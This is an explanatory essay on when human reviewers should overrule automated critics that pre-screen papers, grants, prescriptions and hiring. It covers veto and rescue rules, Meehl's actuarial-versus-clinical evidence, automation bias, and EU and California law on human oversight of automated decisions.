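# When human reviewers should overrule automated critics

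## How an automated floor with a human override works

Automated pre-screening uses software to decide whether work is good enough to go forward before a person reviews it. Conferences use it on papers, funding agencies on grant proposals, hospitals on prescriptions, and software teams on code changes. The software, called a *critic* in each case, may be a fixed rule (block any dose above a limit), a classifier trained on past decisions, or a large language model that reads the whole document and writes a report. The *floor* is the minimum standard a critic applies, and an *override* is a human decision that replaces the critic's verdict on a particular case.

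The usual reason for installing a critic is volume. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, received 9,122 submissions in 2021 and 30,709 in 2026. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) estimates that reviewing the 2026 submissions took about 184,000 expert hours, assuming about three reviews per paper and two hours per review. Three-quarters of those hours went to rejected papers. A critic that turned back the weakest papers early would save part of that effort, but it would also turn back some good ones, which the human override exists to catch.

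### One paper, two verdicts

Arbuzov and colleagues propose an AI gate for conferences that works as a floor. The gate checks the full text of each paper for unclear writing and elementary mistakes in the argument, and human readers judge the merit of the idea. In their simulations, the gate turns back 200 of every 1,000 papers, a rate they chose as part of the design.

Suppose a conference adds a human override to such a gate, and a paper on graph algorithms arrives. The critic finds that a central proof skips a step, and fails the paper. Without the override, the paper would go back to its authors before any reviewer had opened it. Instead, the paper and the critic's report go to an area chair, a senior reviewer who oversees a group of submissions. She reads the proof. If the omission is a real gap, she confirms the failure. If she recognises the missing step as a standard result that everyone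 in that subfield leaves out, she sets the verdict aside and sends the paper on to full review.

Her second option is a *rescue*, an override that passes work the critic failed. It was possible because she had *private information*, meaning relevant facts about a case that the human reviewer has and the critic does not. Here, those facts were the habits of a subfield.

The chair can also override the critic by stopping work that it passed, which is called a *veto*. She might veto a paper, for example, because its main results duplicate those of a manuscript she refereed last year.

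Two judges with two possible verdicts each produce four combinations. An institution needs a rule that turns each combination into an outcome, and there are four obvious candidates:

| Critic | Human | Name | Critic decides | Human decides | Both must approve | Either may approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Agreed pass | Goes on | Goes on | Goes on | Goes on |
| Pass | Fail | Veto, if allowed | Goes on | Stops | Stops | Goes on |
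| Fail | Pass | Rescue, if allowed | Stops | Goes on | Stops | Goes on |
| Fail | Fail | Confirmed failure | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops |

The choice of rule matters only when the critic and the human disagree. It determines whether people can veto work the critic approved and whether they can rescue work it rejected. They can do neither when the critic decides, both when the human decides, only veto when both the critic and the human must approve, and only rescue when approval from either is enough.

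### What each rule costs

The economics paper *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) works out the consequences of this choice for an organisation in which two fallible evaluators judge good and bad projects and can tell each other only "yes" or "no". The organisation accepts more bad projects if either evaluator can approve one alone, and rejects more good projects if both must approve.

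A *false rejection* is good work that the process stops, as would have happened to the graph paper if the chair had never looked at it. A *false pass* is poor or harmful work that the process lets through, such as a paper with fabricated data that gets published. An invented example shows the trade-off between the two. Suppose 1,000 papers arrive and 300 are good. The critic and the human each pass 80% of the good papers and 20% of the poor ones, and they make their mistakes independently.

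| Rule | Human powers | Papers a person must read | False rejections | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic decides | None | 0 | 60 | 140 |
| Human decides | Rescue and veto | 1,000 | 60 | 140 |
| Both must approve | Veto | 380 | 108 | 28 |
| Either may approve | Rescue | 620 | 12 | 252 |

The reading load differs because a veto requires people to read what the critic passed, while a rescue requires them to read what it failed. The errors are equal under the first two rules only because the example assumes the human and the critic are equally accurate.

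The choice between the last two rules comes down to the split verdicts, which here cover 96 good papers and 224 poor ones. Letting them all through is worthwhile only if turning away a good paper costs more than about 2.3 times as much as admitting a poor one. Sah and Stiglitz give the general condition. Let α be the share of good projects, x₁ the gain from a good one and x₂ the loss from a bad one, and let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that an evaluator approves a good and a bad project. Requiring both approvals is better when

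αx₁p₁(1 − p₁) < (1 − α)x₂p₂(1 − p₂).

The left side is half the expected value at stake in split verdicts on good projects, and the right side is half the expected value at stake in split verdicts on bad ones. So a second approval is worth more when bad projects are common or do a lot of damage.

These results depend on the chair judging papers independently of the critic, and that independence is easily lost. A chair who reads the critic's report before the paper will tend to repeat some of the critic's mistakes. If she followed the critic every time, all four rules would yield the same 60 false rejections and 140 false passes, and her review would add nothing.

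The four rules are also cruder than most real overrides, since each treats every split of a given kind alike, whereas the chair can side with the critic on one paper and against it on the next. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out what such case-by-case judgment has to achieve. They assume that the final decision never departs from a verdict on which human and machine agree. The combination is then more accurate than either of them alone exactly when two conditions hold:

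- where the final decision follows the human against the machine, the machine is wrong more often than right;
- where it follows the machine against the human, the human is wrong more often than right.

Human overrides reduce errors if people are right more than half the time when they overrule the critic. If they override it 100 times and are right in 60 cases, the process makes 20 fewer errors than the critic would have made alone, but if they are right in only 40, it makes 20 more.

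That test treats all errors as equally harmful, but often they aren't, so an override can improve the results of a process while lowering its accuracy. If a false rejection does three times as much harm as a false pass, rescuing 100 rejected papers is worthwhile even when only 30 of them are good, because passing 70 poor papers does less harm than rejecting 30 good ones.

### Granting one power without the other

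Institutions do separate the power to veto a paper from the power to rescue one. At Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025 for papers written mainly by AI agents, human experts had something close to the first power but not the second. According to *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025), three language-model reviewers assessed each of 253 complete submissions. Human experts then read only the 79 with the highest scores, so they could help keep a high-scoring paper out but could not argue for any of the other 174. The programme committee used both sets of reviews to accept 48 papers.

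*AllotNet* (2026) describes a system for allocating humanitarian aid that has the reverse priority. The system may queue cases for people to review, but it "may not reject anyone on its own." This rule gives every applicant the system would reject a chance to be approved by a person, and an organisation could adopt it even if nobody reviewed the system's approvals.

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can "disregard, override or reverse" an output in any particular situation. That wording covers both wrong passes and wrong failures.

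### Why a floor is lopsided

When an automated critic serves as a floor, work that fails its check stops by default, while work that passes only goes on to further review.

In the design that Arbuzov and colleagues simulate, 800 of 1,000 papers pass the gate. Some of the submitting authors then rank short summaries of these papers, leaving 300 finalists. Each finalist gets three full reviews, and the conference accepts 245. Human reviewers have two chances to reject a poor paper that the gate let through, but they never see a good paper that it stopped.

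A false pass in this design mainly wastes reading time. An unsound paper may look fine in summary, reach the finalists and use up about six hours of full review before someone finds the flaw. Preventing that waste is the authors' main argument for the gate, which they leave optional. Their model cannot measure this benefit because it assumes that a summary is as revealing as the full paper. In the model, the gate brings a modest saving, from 3.8 to 3.4 expert hours per submission, with about equally good selection.

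A veto at the floor therefore mostly duplicates work that later reviewers will do, whereas no later step can substitute for a rescue. This argument holds only where further review follows. Once prescribing software passes an order, there may be few checks left before the patient receives the drug, and a false pass can cause harm the same day.

False rejections are also harder to discover than false acceptances. A funder can see which of the projects it paid for failed, but not what the rejected projects would have achieved with its money. Statisticians call this the problem of *selective labels*, in which outcomes are visible only for the cases let through. A critic with many false rejections can therefore look excellent on the records an institution keeps.

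### How firmly a verdict binds

Many designs fall between a verdict that nobody can override and one that anybody can ignore, and the terms for them come from hospital software. A *soft stop* is a warning that the user can dismiss, with or without giving a reason. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes a system in which clinicians who overrode an alert about a kidney patient's blood pressure had to choose a reason from a list, such as a plan to repeat the measurement. Grant review also uses soft stops. Under the "la Caixa" Foundation's *HealthCare Research 2026 Call eligibility evaluation guidelines*, an AI tool flags possible errors in a reviewer's report when the reviewer submits it, and the reviewer decides whether to act on them.

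A *hard stop* is a verdict that the user can override only by involving a second person. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* gives the example of an order that the software blocks until the doctor has consulted an expert such as a pharmacist. Involving another person takes time, and *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* mentions a near-hard stop that led to clinically important delays in treatment.

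The same verdict can bind some people and not others. The people who submitted the graph paper cannot get it past the gate by themselves, but the area chair can let it through.

### Too much trust and too little

How well the chair uses her power depends partly on how she responds to machines. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated verdict despite evidence that it is wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, researchers first described this bias in aviation. The review cites an experiment in which radiologists misread far more mammograms when software suggested the wrong category.

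*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject an automated verdict that one would accept from a person. An editor shows it by ignoring a statistical error that a program flags, then acting on it when a colleague raises it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) recounts early experiments that found a version of this in people who had watched an algorithm err. They discounted its forecasts even when it still outperformed the human alternative. In other experiments, lay people did the opposite and gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to a person's.

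Automation bias leads to too few overrides and algorithm aversion to too many, but the override rate alone is not enough to detect either. If chairs overrule the critic on one failed paper in a hundred, the critic may be very good, or the chairs may be accepting its decisions without reading the papers.

### Overrides and appeals

A reviewer makes an override within the review process, usually before the institution announces a decision, and the person judged need not know that the reviewer disagreed with the critic. An *appeal* is a challenge by the person judged after receiving the decision. Institutions can provide for overrides without allowing appeals. Under the "la Caixa" Foundation's *Rules for participation CaixaResearch Health Call 2025*, experts will check every proposal an AI model flags for dismissal, but applicants cannot appeal.

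An appeal can give the institution facts that neither the critic nor the reviewer had. But appeals can correct only the false rejections that someone has the time and confidence to contest, and they don't catch false passes, because nobody appeals a pass.

### Three positions and four questions

There are three views on who should prevail when a human reviewer and an automated critic disagree. The first is that the critic's verdict should normally stand, because people who overrule it tend to introduce more errors than they remove. The second is that a person must always have the final say, however accurate the critic is, because someone has to answer for the decision. The third is that authority should depend on which error does more harm. Under this view, reviewers could pass work the critic rejected where false rejections are worse, and reject work the critic passed where false passes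 are worse.

Four questions divide them:

- Do overrides improve decisions, once the correct verdicts that people undo are set against the wrong ones they repair?
- Do people notice a critic's errors when its verdict is already in front of them?
- Who reviews better, people or the critic?
- How hard should it be to override the critic?

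## The case for letting the automated verdict stand

The view that people should seldom overrule an automated critic grew out of studies that social scientists have run since the 1920s. In these studies, an expert and a formula each predict how a group of people will turn out, and the researcher later counts which was right more often. The American psychologist Paul Meehl collected the early studies in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) and the experts had been more accurate in only one of them. In 1989, Meehl and two other psychologists, Robyn Dawes and David Faust, reviewed the evidence again in *Science* and warned clinicians against departing from a formula, even when they knew things about a patient that it left out.

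### The question Meehl asked

Meehl's claim is narrower than its reputation suggests. As Recht (2025) explains in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, it concerns whether actuarial rules or clinical judgement predict more accurately when a decision has only a few possible outcomes and the data are fixed. An actuarial rule predicts from past frequencies. For example, it predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole from the rate at which prisoners with the same record reoffended before. Clinical judgement is whatever informal process goes on in a specialist's head. Both methods must use the same data, and each is scored on its average performance over many cases, so a brilliant call on one case counts for no more than a routine one.

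A conference's minimum standard for papers fits this description fairly well. Each paper either passes or fails, the critic and the area chair can read the same manuscript, and organisers who want few errors overall are already judging both by their average performance.

A formula can use human impressions as data. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, stress that the comparison concerns how someone combines the data, not where the data came from. In one study extracted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, skilled case readers rated specific features of clients' first interviews, and a crude formula that combined their ratings correlated 0.52 with the clients' later progress in a fresh sample of 47. When the same readers predicted progress directly from the interviews, their forecasts had no validity and they disagreed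 with one another.

Even when an area chair feels that a paper is unlike the others, her sense of what becomes of such papers comes from papers she has seen. Some psychologists of Meehl's day objected to statistical prediction because every person is unique. Gordon Allport argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that this delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so, because the causes in his own life make it certain one way or the other. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill answered this kind of objection in medicine by arguing that if each patient really were unique, a doctor's experience of earlier patients would be no guide either.

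### What the contests showed

In the earliest study Meehl found, the sociologist Ernest Burgess examined 1,000 parole cases in Illinois. His formula counted how many of 21 facts about a man, such as his age and whether he had held a job, were favourable. Recht reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

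Two prison psychiatrists also made predictions. By Meehl's figures, their predictions of success were right 85% and 80% of the time, against 76% for the formula. Their predictions of failure were right only 30% and 51% of the time, against 69% for the formula. The psychiatrists could also answer "doubtful", while the formula had to make a prediction in every case, so Meehl judged the formula better. Recht, using a pass mark of ten favourable facts, gives the formula 86% for predicted successes and 51% for predicted failures, which would match or beat both psychiatrists on both measures.

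Experts gained surprisingly little from having more information than an equation used. At the University of Minnesota in 1939, a clerk predicted the first-term grades of 162 freshmen by putting their high-school rank and an aptitude score into an equation. Experienced counsellors had both numbers, as well as further tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. The clerk's predictions correlated 0.45 with the men's grades and 0.70 with the women's. The counsellors' correlations were 0.35 and 0.69, and the differences were not significant. At Harvard a few years earlier, three members of the freshman dean's office read letters of recommendation and students' own statements. One predicted slightly better than an equation that didn't use that material, and the other two did slightly worse.

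Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in 1989 from studies of this kind that additional information "often does nothing to close the gap between the two methods" (quoted in Manski and Sheshinski, 2023, *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*).

Meehl was more careful about his early evidence than many who later cited it. He counted 16 to 20 relevant studies, and all but one were about predicting success in training or schooling, a return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis. He often could not tell how skilled the clinicians were. Some formulas had an unfair advantage because researchers had tested them on the same cases used to fit them.

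Later researchers had much more to work with. William Grove and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 comparisons in a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones. They covered mechanical rules of every kind, meaning any fixed procedure that turns data into a prediction, and counted a small difference between the two sides as a draw. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) looked only at statistical formulas and compiled 48 comparisons. Recht reports the shares that each team found:

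| Meta-analysis | Comparisons | Rule better | About equal | Clinician better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues | 136 | 46% | 48% | Just under 6% |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues | 48 | 52% | 38% | 10% |

In the larger analysis, the rules that won also tended to win by wide margins.

The most common result there is a draw, and Meehl's side counts draws in its favour because formulas cost less. In a 1986 article, which *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* also excerpts, he argued that it is unethical for a psychologist to forecast something important about a student or a prisoner with the less accurate method and charge ten times as much for it, even if that method feels warmer. For a conference, a draw would mean that the hours chairs spend second-guessing the floor do not make decisions more accurate.

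Most of these contests set an expert alone against a formula alone, but a reviewer deciding whether to override has seen the automated verdict. Melton's study of 543 freshmen came closer to that situation. Fourteen counsellors, all graduate students, predicted grades straight after an interview of 45 minutes to an hour. Eleven were less accurate than a two-variable equation, and the other three were not significantly more accurate. When counsellors knew the equation's prediction before making their own, they still tended to do worse than the equation, though this result was of borderline significance. The counsellors who predicted poorly gained most from seeing the equation's prediction, and caught up with the good ones. This is early and fairly thin evidence on overrides, and field studies have since tested them on real decisions.

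### Why a rule wins on average

Recht argues that the results should surprise nobody, because it can be proved briefly that a statistical rule is the best possible answer to the question Meehl posed.

Suppose there are N papers. For paper i, let xᵢ stand for all the data that the judge may use, and let yᵢ be 1 if the paper is in fact poor and 0 if it is good. The judge makes a prediction pᵢ, and a penalty S(pᵢ, yᵢ) measures how bad that prediction was. The judge's overall result is the average penalty:

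S_avg = (1/N) Σᵢ S(pᵢ, yᵢ).

Now put papers with identical data into groups. A judge who has only those data has no grounds for treating two papers in one group differently, so every paper in the group receives the same prediction, p(x). Let nₓ be the number of papers in a group and qₓ the share of them that are poor. The same average then becomes

S_avg = Σₓ (nₓ/N) [qₓ S(p(x), 1) + (1 − qₓ) S(p(x), 0)].

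Each group's prediction affects only that group's bracket, so the judge can get the lowest total by choosing the prediction that makes each bracket smallest. This choice depends only on the group's rate, qₓ, and the penalty everyone agreed on beforehand.

If the penalty is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one, the bracket equals 1 − qₓ when the judge predicts "poor" and qₓ when the judge predicts "good". The best verdict is therefore the more common outcome in the group. If judges instead give a probability p, and the penalty is the squared error (the Brier score), the bracket equals qₓ(p − 1)² + (1 − qₓ)p². This is smallest at p = qₓ, so the best forecast is the group's own rate.

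A human reviewer with the same data can match this rule by making the same predictions, but any advantage she gains by making different ones is luck and will average out over many cases.

Recht acknowledges that nobody knows qₓ in advance, so a working rule has to estimate it from past cases and assume that new ones will be similar. The proof therefore applies only to the best possible rule, and the critic a conference actually uses may be much worse. Its designers may have chosen too few features, or so many that no stable pattern emerges. Missing data can also make it less accurate. Because accuracy can also decline as a system ages, technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems, whereas medical risk scores may stay unchanged for decades even though they lose their effectiveness within years.

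A language-model critic told to look for weak proofs follows a procedure, but that does not make it an actuarial rule. Until its users have compared its verdicts with how papers turned out, they cannot claim that Meehl's results apply to it.

### How often an override must be right

Take an invented group of 100 submissions that look alike to the critic, 80 of them poor. Failing all 100 gives the right verdict 80 times. A reviewer then rescues 15, and the result depends on how many of those 15 are good:

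| What the reviewer does | Good papers rescued | Poor papers rescued | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves all 100 failed | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Rescues 15 at random | 3 | 12 | 71 |
| Rescues 15, of which 5 are good | 5 | 10 | 75 |
| Rescues 15, of which 9 are good | 9 | 6 | 83 |

When both kinds of error are equally harmful, as the test from Campagner and colleagues implies, overrides help only if more than half of them are correct. Nine correct overrides out of 15 meet that threshold, but five do not.

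The reviewer who found five good papers has some ability to tell the papers apart, since a third of the ones she rescued were good, compared with a fifth of the whole group. But she still made the results worse. An expert can know something the critic doesn't and still do worse than it, because a little extra knowledge isn't enough to justify overruling a verdict that is probably right.

How strong a reviewer's evidence must be to justify overruling the critic depends on the share of poor papers in the group. Here there are four poor papers for every good one, so whatever she notices about a paper must be more than four times as likely to appear in a good paper as in a poor one. If only 55 of the 100 were poor, the ratio would need to exceed about 1.2, and if 95 were poor, it would need to exceed 19. Reviewers therefore have the best chance of improving on a critic when its estimate of the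 odds is close to even, provided that estimate is sound.

### The professor's broken leg

The best-known objection to letting the automated verdict stand comes from Meehl himself. In his example, an actuarial table predicts that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on Friday, because he goes on 90% of Fridays. But this week he has a broken leg, and anyone who knows that will rightly lower the probability to nearly zero.

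The broken leg is private information, and so was the area chair's knowledge that everyone in her subfield leaves out a certain step in a proof. Meehl accepted that people can notice such things when a formula cannot, but he replied that their noticing has a success rate. Once the clinician has made a definite guess, he wrote, "we can check up on him actuarially." A clinician's feeling of being surer than usual can be checked in the same way. The book ends on this point, warning that "always the actuary will have the final word." If people who say "this one is different" turn out to be right less often than the actuarial table, it is sensible to ignore them.

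A conference could record every paper its chairs rescue from an automated rejection, along with the reason. After a few hundred papers, it would know how many of those rescued for a "standard omission" had survived full review. Rescues can be checked this way because the paper goes on to be read closely, whereas a veto stops the paper and usually leaves no further evidence of whether the decision was right.

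Real broken legs are valuable, and Manski and Sheshinski show how to calculate their value. They compare a planner, who can impose one choice on everyone who shares the same public data, with individuals who choose for themselves and also have private data. If the individuals reason perfectly, letting them choose is never worse than the mandate. The gain is the share of cases in which private information changes the best choice, multiplied by the average benefit of changing it.

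Suppose that 10 of the 100 papers have a feature that only the reviewer can recognise, and that 8 of these 10 are good. If the reviewer passes all 10, 8 of the verdicts are right, compared with 2 if they are left failed. This raises the total number of right verdicts from 80 to 86.

Her gain shrinks if she also thinks she sees the feature in papers that lack it. The other 90 contain 12 good papers and 78 poor ones, so each mistaken rescue loses about 0.73 correct verdicts on average. If she rescues nine of those 90, she can expect to lose more than the six she gained. A reviewer who spots every genuine exception but imagines one in a tenth of ordinary cases would therefore do better to let all the critic's verdicts stand. When Manski and Sheshinski allow for such mistakes in their model, either the mandate or free choice can come out ahead.

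### Where the argument runs out

According to Recht, Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions and claimed an advantage for statistics only where the answer came from a short list. Whether a proof has a gap is a short-list question, but how to repair the proof and what the paper might lead to are open-ended. The conference gate that Arbuzov and colleagues simulate roughly follows this division, since it leaves people to judge the merit of the idea.

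The data must also be in a form that a machine can read. In 1954 a person had to watch a patient's face and write down what it showed before any formula could use it, and as late as 1986 Meehl noted that computers could barely recognise printed characters. Language models now process entire health records, which has removed much of the human reviewer's advantage. She still has an advantage when she knows facts that aren't in the file, such as the contents of a manuscript she refereed last year. Even then, the case readers' results suggest that instead of overriding the verdict, she could record the fact and use a tested rule to determine how much weight it deserves.

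The proof also needs an outcome that everyone accepts, which is a harder problem. Reoffending is an event, although people argue about how to count it, but a "poor" paper might be one that later reviewers reject, one with an error in it, or one that nobody has used ten years on. A critic tuned to predict any of these may do badly on the others. If the chosen outcome is what reviewers later decide, then a chair who rescues an unconventional paper is counted as wrong whenever those reviewers dislike it, even if the paper is right. Recht calls the contest "rigged" because whoever picks the measure has already determined which procedure is best. Doctors and judges often weigh benefits that the measure omits, and a patient or defendant cares about their own case, not the average.

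Recht also points out that professionals who routinely defer to software gradually lose expertise and become complacent. If a conference never let its chairs overrule the critic, few of them might still be able to tell when the critic had become outdated.

Manski and Sheshinski argue that even if everyone agrees on the outcome and the critic predicts it well, this does not settle who should decide. The psychologists compared predictions of risk, but a good decision also depends on how much the person affected values each possible result.

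The main example is breast cancer. An American guideline recommends routine surveillance for women whose predicted five-year risk of invasive cancer is below 1.7%, and something more aggressive, such as more frequent mammograms, for women above that line. The tool predicts risk from eight facts, including how many of a woman's close female relatives have had the disease. It doesn't consider how many close female relatives she has in total or how old the affected ones were when they fell ill, though her doctor may know both.

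Suppose a woman's true risk is 3%, and the threshold that determines her care lies between 1.5% and 3%. The tool estimates her risk at 1.5% and her doctor guesses 10%. The tool's estimate is much closer to the truth but leads to the wrong care, while the doctor's leads to the right care because it is on the correct side of the threshold. The decision therefore depends on how often each of them falls on the wrong side and how much harm those errors cause.

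Most of the old contests scored yes-or-no forecasts, and a forecaster who treats both errors as equally bad will answer "yes" whenever the chance seems to be above one half. We can't tell from such answers how well anyone would judge a risk of around 1.7%. Manski and Sheshinski conclude that the psychological research is not enough to justify making doctors follow guidelines, and that the better arrangement depends on the setting.

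Evidence from medical diagnosis also supports letting the verdict stand. The *Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (2015) found that rules were rarely superior to clinicians in the limited studies available. Methods that cleared more patients generally missed more disease, and its reviewers thought that rules and clinicians differed mainly in where they drew the line between sick and healthy. Similarly, a chair who accepts many papers that the critic rejected may judge papers no better or worse than the critic does, and just be more willing to risk accepting a poor one.

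## The case for giving a person the last word

A chair who overrules the critic may add errors. The chair who rescued 15 look-alike papers, for example, reduced the number of correct verdicts from 80 to 75. Anyone who still wants her to have the last word must justify the five extra errors. Law and policy provide three reasons, none of which assumes that she judges better than the software: somebody must be accountable for the decision, the author must be able to contest it before somebody who can change it, and some decisions are legitimate only if a person makes them.

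These answers call for different arrangements. The "la Caixa" Foundation's rules involve a person in each refusal but allow no appeal. A funder could instead let software refuse proposals on its own and have a panel hear every complaint afterwards.

### Somebody has to answer for it

Answering for a decision means giving reasons for it, taking questions about them, and facing consequences if they were bad. A language model can give reasons, but nobody can dismiss it, fine it or revoke its licence. If it fails the paper on graphs for skipping a step, an author who asks why needs an answer from a person who has looked at the proof and will defend the verdict.

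This argument does not by itself justify a human check on every paper. A carmaker is responsible for faulty brakes even though no employee approves each stop. Programme chairs could take responsibility for an automated critic in the same way, by publishing its error rate and resigning if it performed very badly. But they could explain a particular rejection only by forwarding the critic's report. How much human checking the argument justifies therefore depends on whether the institution owes people an account of the system or of their own case.

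Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets the people assigned to oversee them understand their limits, interpret their output and halt them. The two points most relevant to overrides are in the fourth paragraph. Point (d) covers the power to override the system and the power to decide, in a particular situation, not to use it at all. Point (b) addresses people who could override the system but never do, by requiring that overseers be able to stay aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which the Act calls automation bias.

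Neither point requires anyone to examine a case. An employer could satisfy both with a recruiter who is able to reverse any score but never does. The fifth paragraph is stricter about one use, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law.

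The paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* questions how anyone would enforce the duty in point (b). It also argues that by concentrating on providers, the Act does too little about two causes of the bias, design and context. A software company can put a warning about over-reliance in the manual, but the employer decides whether a recruiter gets two minutes or twenty for each application.

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind the makers of these systems. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, credit scoring and border control. Nine days before that date, the EU published an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to its preamble, late technical standards and slow national preparations had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The new date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027, according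 to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS's page, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. AI in products that already fall under EU safety law has until 2 August 2028. Annex III does not mention peer review, so a conference's automated floor would fall outside it whatever the date.

Hiring is clearly covered, and it shows how limited a "final decision" can be. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical pipeline. Software extracts the facts from each CV, encodes them, scores the candidate against the job and ranks the candidates to produce a shortlist. Recruiters then review the shortlist and make the final decision. A recruiter who sees only the shortlist can reject people the software ranked highly but can't reconsider anyone it left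 out, so the software's ranking is final for those candidates. The power in point (d) would help them only if a recruiter sometimes looked beyond the shortlist.

Punzi and colleagues add that many such systems run on another company's language model, and that company may not give the system's provider the technical details it needs. The employer may then struggle to oversee a tool that its own supplier does not fully understand.

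### Reaching someone who can change it

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention.

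Three exceptions allow a fully automated decision: if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must still give the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

Suppose a lender's software refuses a loan because of an unpaid debt, and the lender relies on the contract exception. The applicant can insist that an employee review the case, and she can then dispute the refusal by explaining that the debt belongs to someone else with the same name. Here the applicant has the private information, so a hearing can make the decision more accurate. Its defenders rest their case on a different benefit, which is that even an applicant who loses has had the chance to put her side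 to someone with the power to change the decision.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a clerk who approves every output were enough to make a decision human, any organisation could escape the article by hiring one. European data protection authorities ruled this out in guidelines they adopted in 2018. Human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

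The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that a woman would repay, and a lender refused her a loan after receiving negative information from the agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would owe her the protections of Article 22, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and a human at the lender would have.

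It is arguable whether rejecting a conference paper is significant enough for Article 22 to apply, but the court's reasoning carries over to an automated minimum standard that chairs can override. If chairs confirm nearly everything the critic fails, establishing who is deciding would require examining what the chairs do with the papers, not just their formal role.

### Decisions reserved for people

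The legitimacy argument is that a person is entitled to a judgement from someone who can grasp what the outcome means to them. Of the three arguments, it is the only one that would keep its full force if the automated critic never erred. There would then be little to contest, and answering for the critic would be easy, but some people would still object to letting it sentence a defendant or end a patient's treatment.

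PREreview, a platform where researchers publish reviews of papers that no journal has yet accepted, takes a view of this kind about criticism itself. It expects people to author all reviews, under the policy Sansing (2026) sets out in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews*. If a reviewer declares that AI helped with the ideas or the structure, the review carries a label near the top and doesn't go on the reviewer's public research record. Readers should know whether a person or a machine wrote a review, Sansing writes, "regardless of the quality of the review." This argument differs from Meehl's dispute because showing that machines write better reviews would not answer it.

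It is hard to say how far the argument extends. Few authors would demand that a human decide whether their paper uses the wrong template. More would feel that a peer ought to judge the merit of their idea, since that is what peer review is supposed to be. But an author whose sound paper a tired reviewer wrongly rejects gets little comfort from knowing the reviewer was human. The argument also doesn't establish how many extra errors a human decision is worth, so people who agree with it can disagree completely about the 80 and the 75.

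A California law, SB 1120, in force since January 2025, governs health plans and insurers that use software to help judge whether care is medically necessary. The software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" based, in whole or in part, on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that determination. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances.

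The ban covers denying, delaying and modifying, which all give the patient less than the doctor requested, or give it later. It doesn't mention approving. The sentence that reserves every determination of medical necessity for licensed professionals refers back to an older provision, which limits only who may deny or modify a request. It therefore doesn't restrict approvals either, though a strict reader might apply it to them. An insurer can let software approve routine requests immediately and send the rest to a physician. The patient gets the treatment if either of them approves, as in the AllotNet design for humanitarian aid.

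The legitimacy argument doesn't explain that asymmetry. If it were wrong in itself for a machine to decide what care someone receives, a machine's approval would be as objectionable as its refusal. The other two arguments explain it better, because patients seldom demand reasons for an approval or contest one. Legislators may also have thought that wrongly withholding treatment does more harm than wrongly paying for it, in which case human review is a means of preventing the more harmful error.

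### What CHI 2027 kept for its chairs

CHI, a leading conference on human–computer interaction, received 6,730 complete submissions for its 2026 meeting. Its chairs used a step called the assisted desk reject to reject papers before full review. CHI 2026 (2025) listed grounds for doing so, including a "grossly insufficient" review of earlier literature, grossly insufficient data for the claim, and a contribution much too small for the paper's length.

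CHI 2027's *Papers Review Process* describes four software tools that the organisers planned to use. One checks whether each submission is complete, another matches papers to reviewers, and a third flags possible desk rejections, which chairs then check. Ordinary grounds for desk rejection include authors' names left in the text and the wrong template. The fourth tool was to assess each paper's originality, correctness, novelty, importance and clarity, and write a report. If the report suggested an early rejection, an associate chair would read it with the paper and form her own view. If she agreed, a subcommunity chair, who oversees 10 to 15 associate chairs, and a papers chair would both have to confirm the decision before the authors heard anything. The associate chair would then give the authors written feedback.

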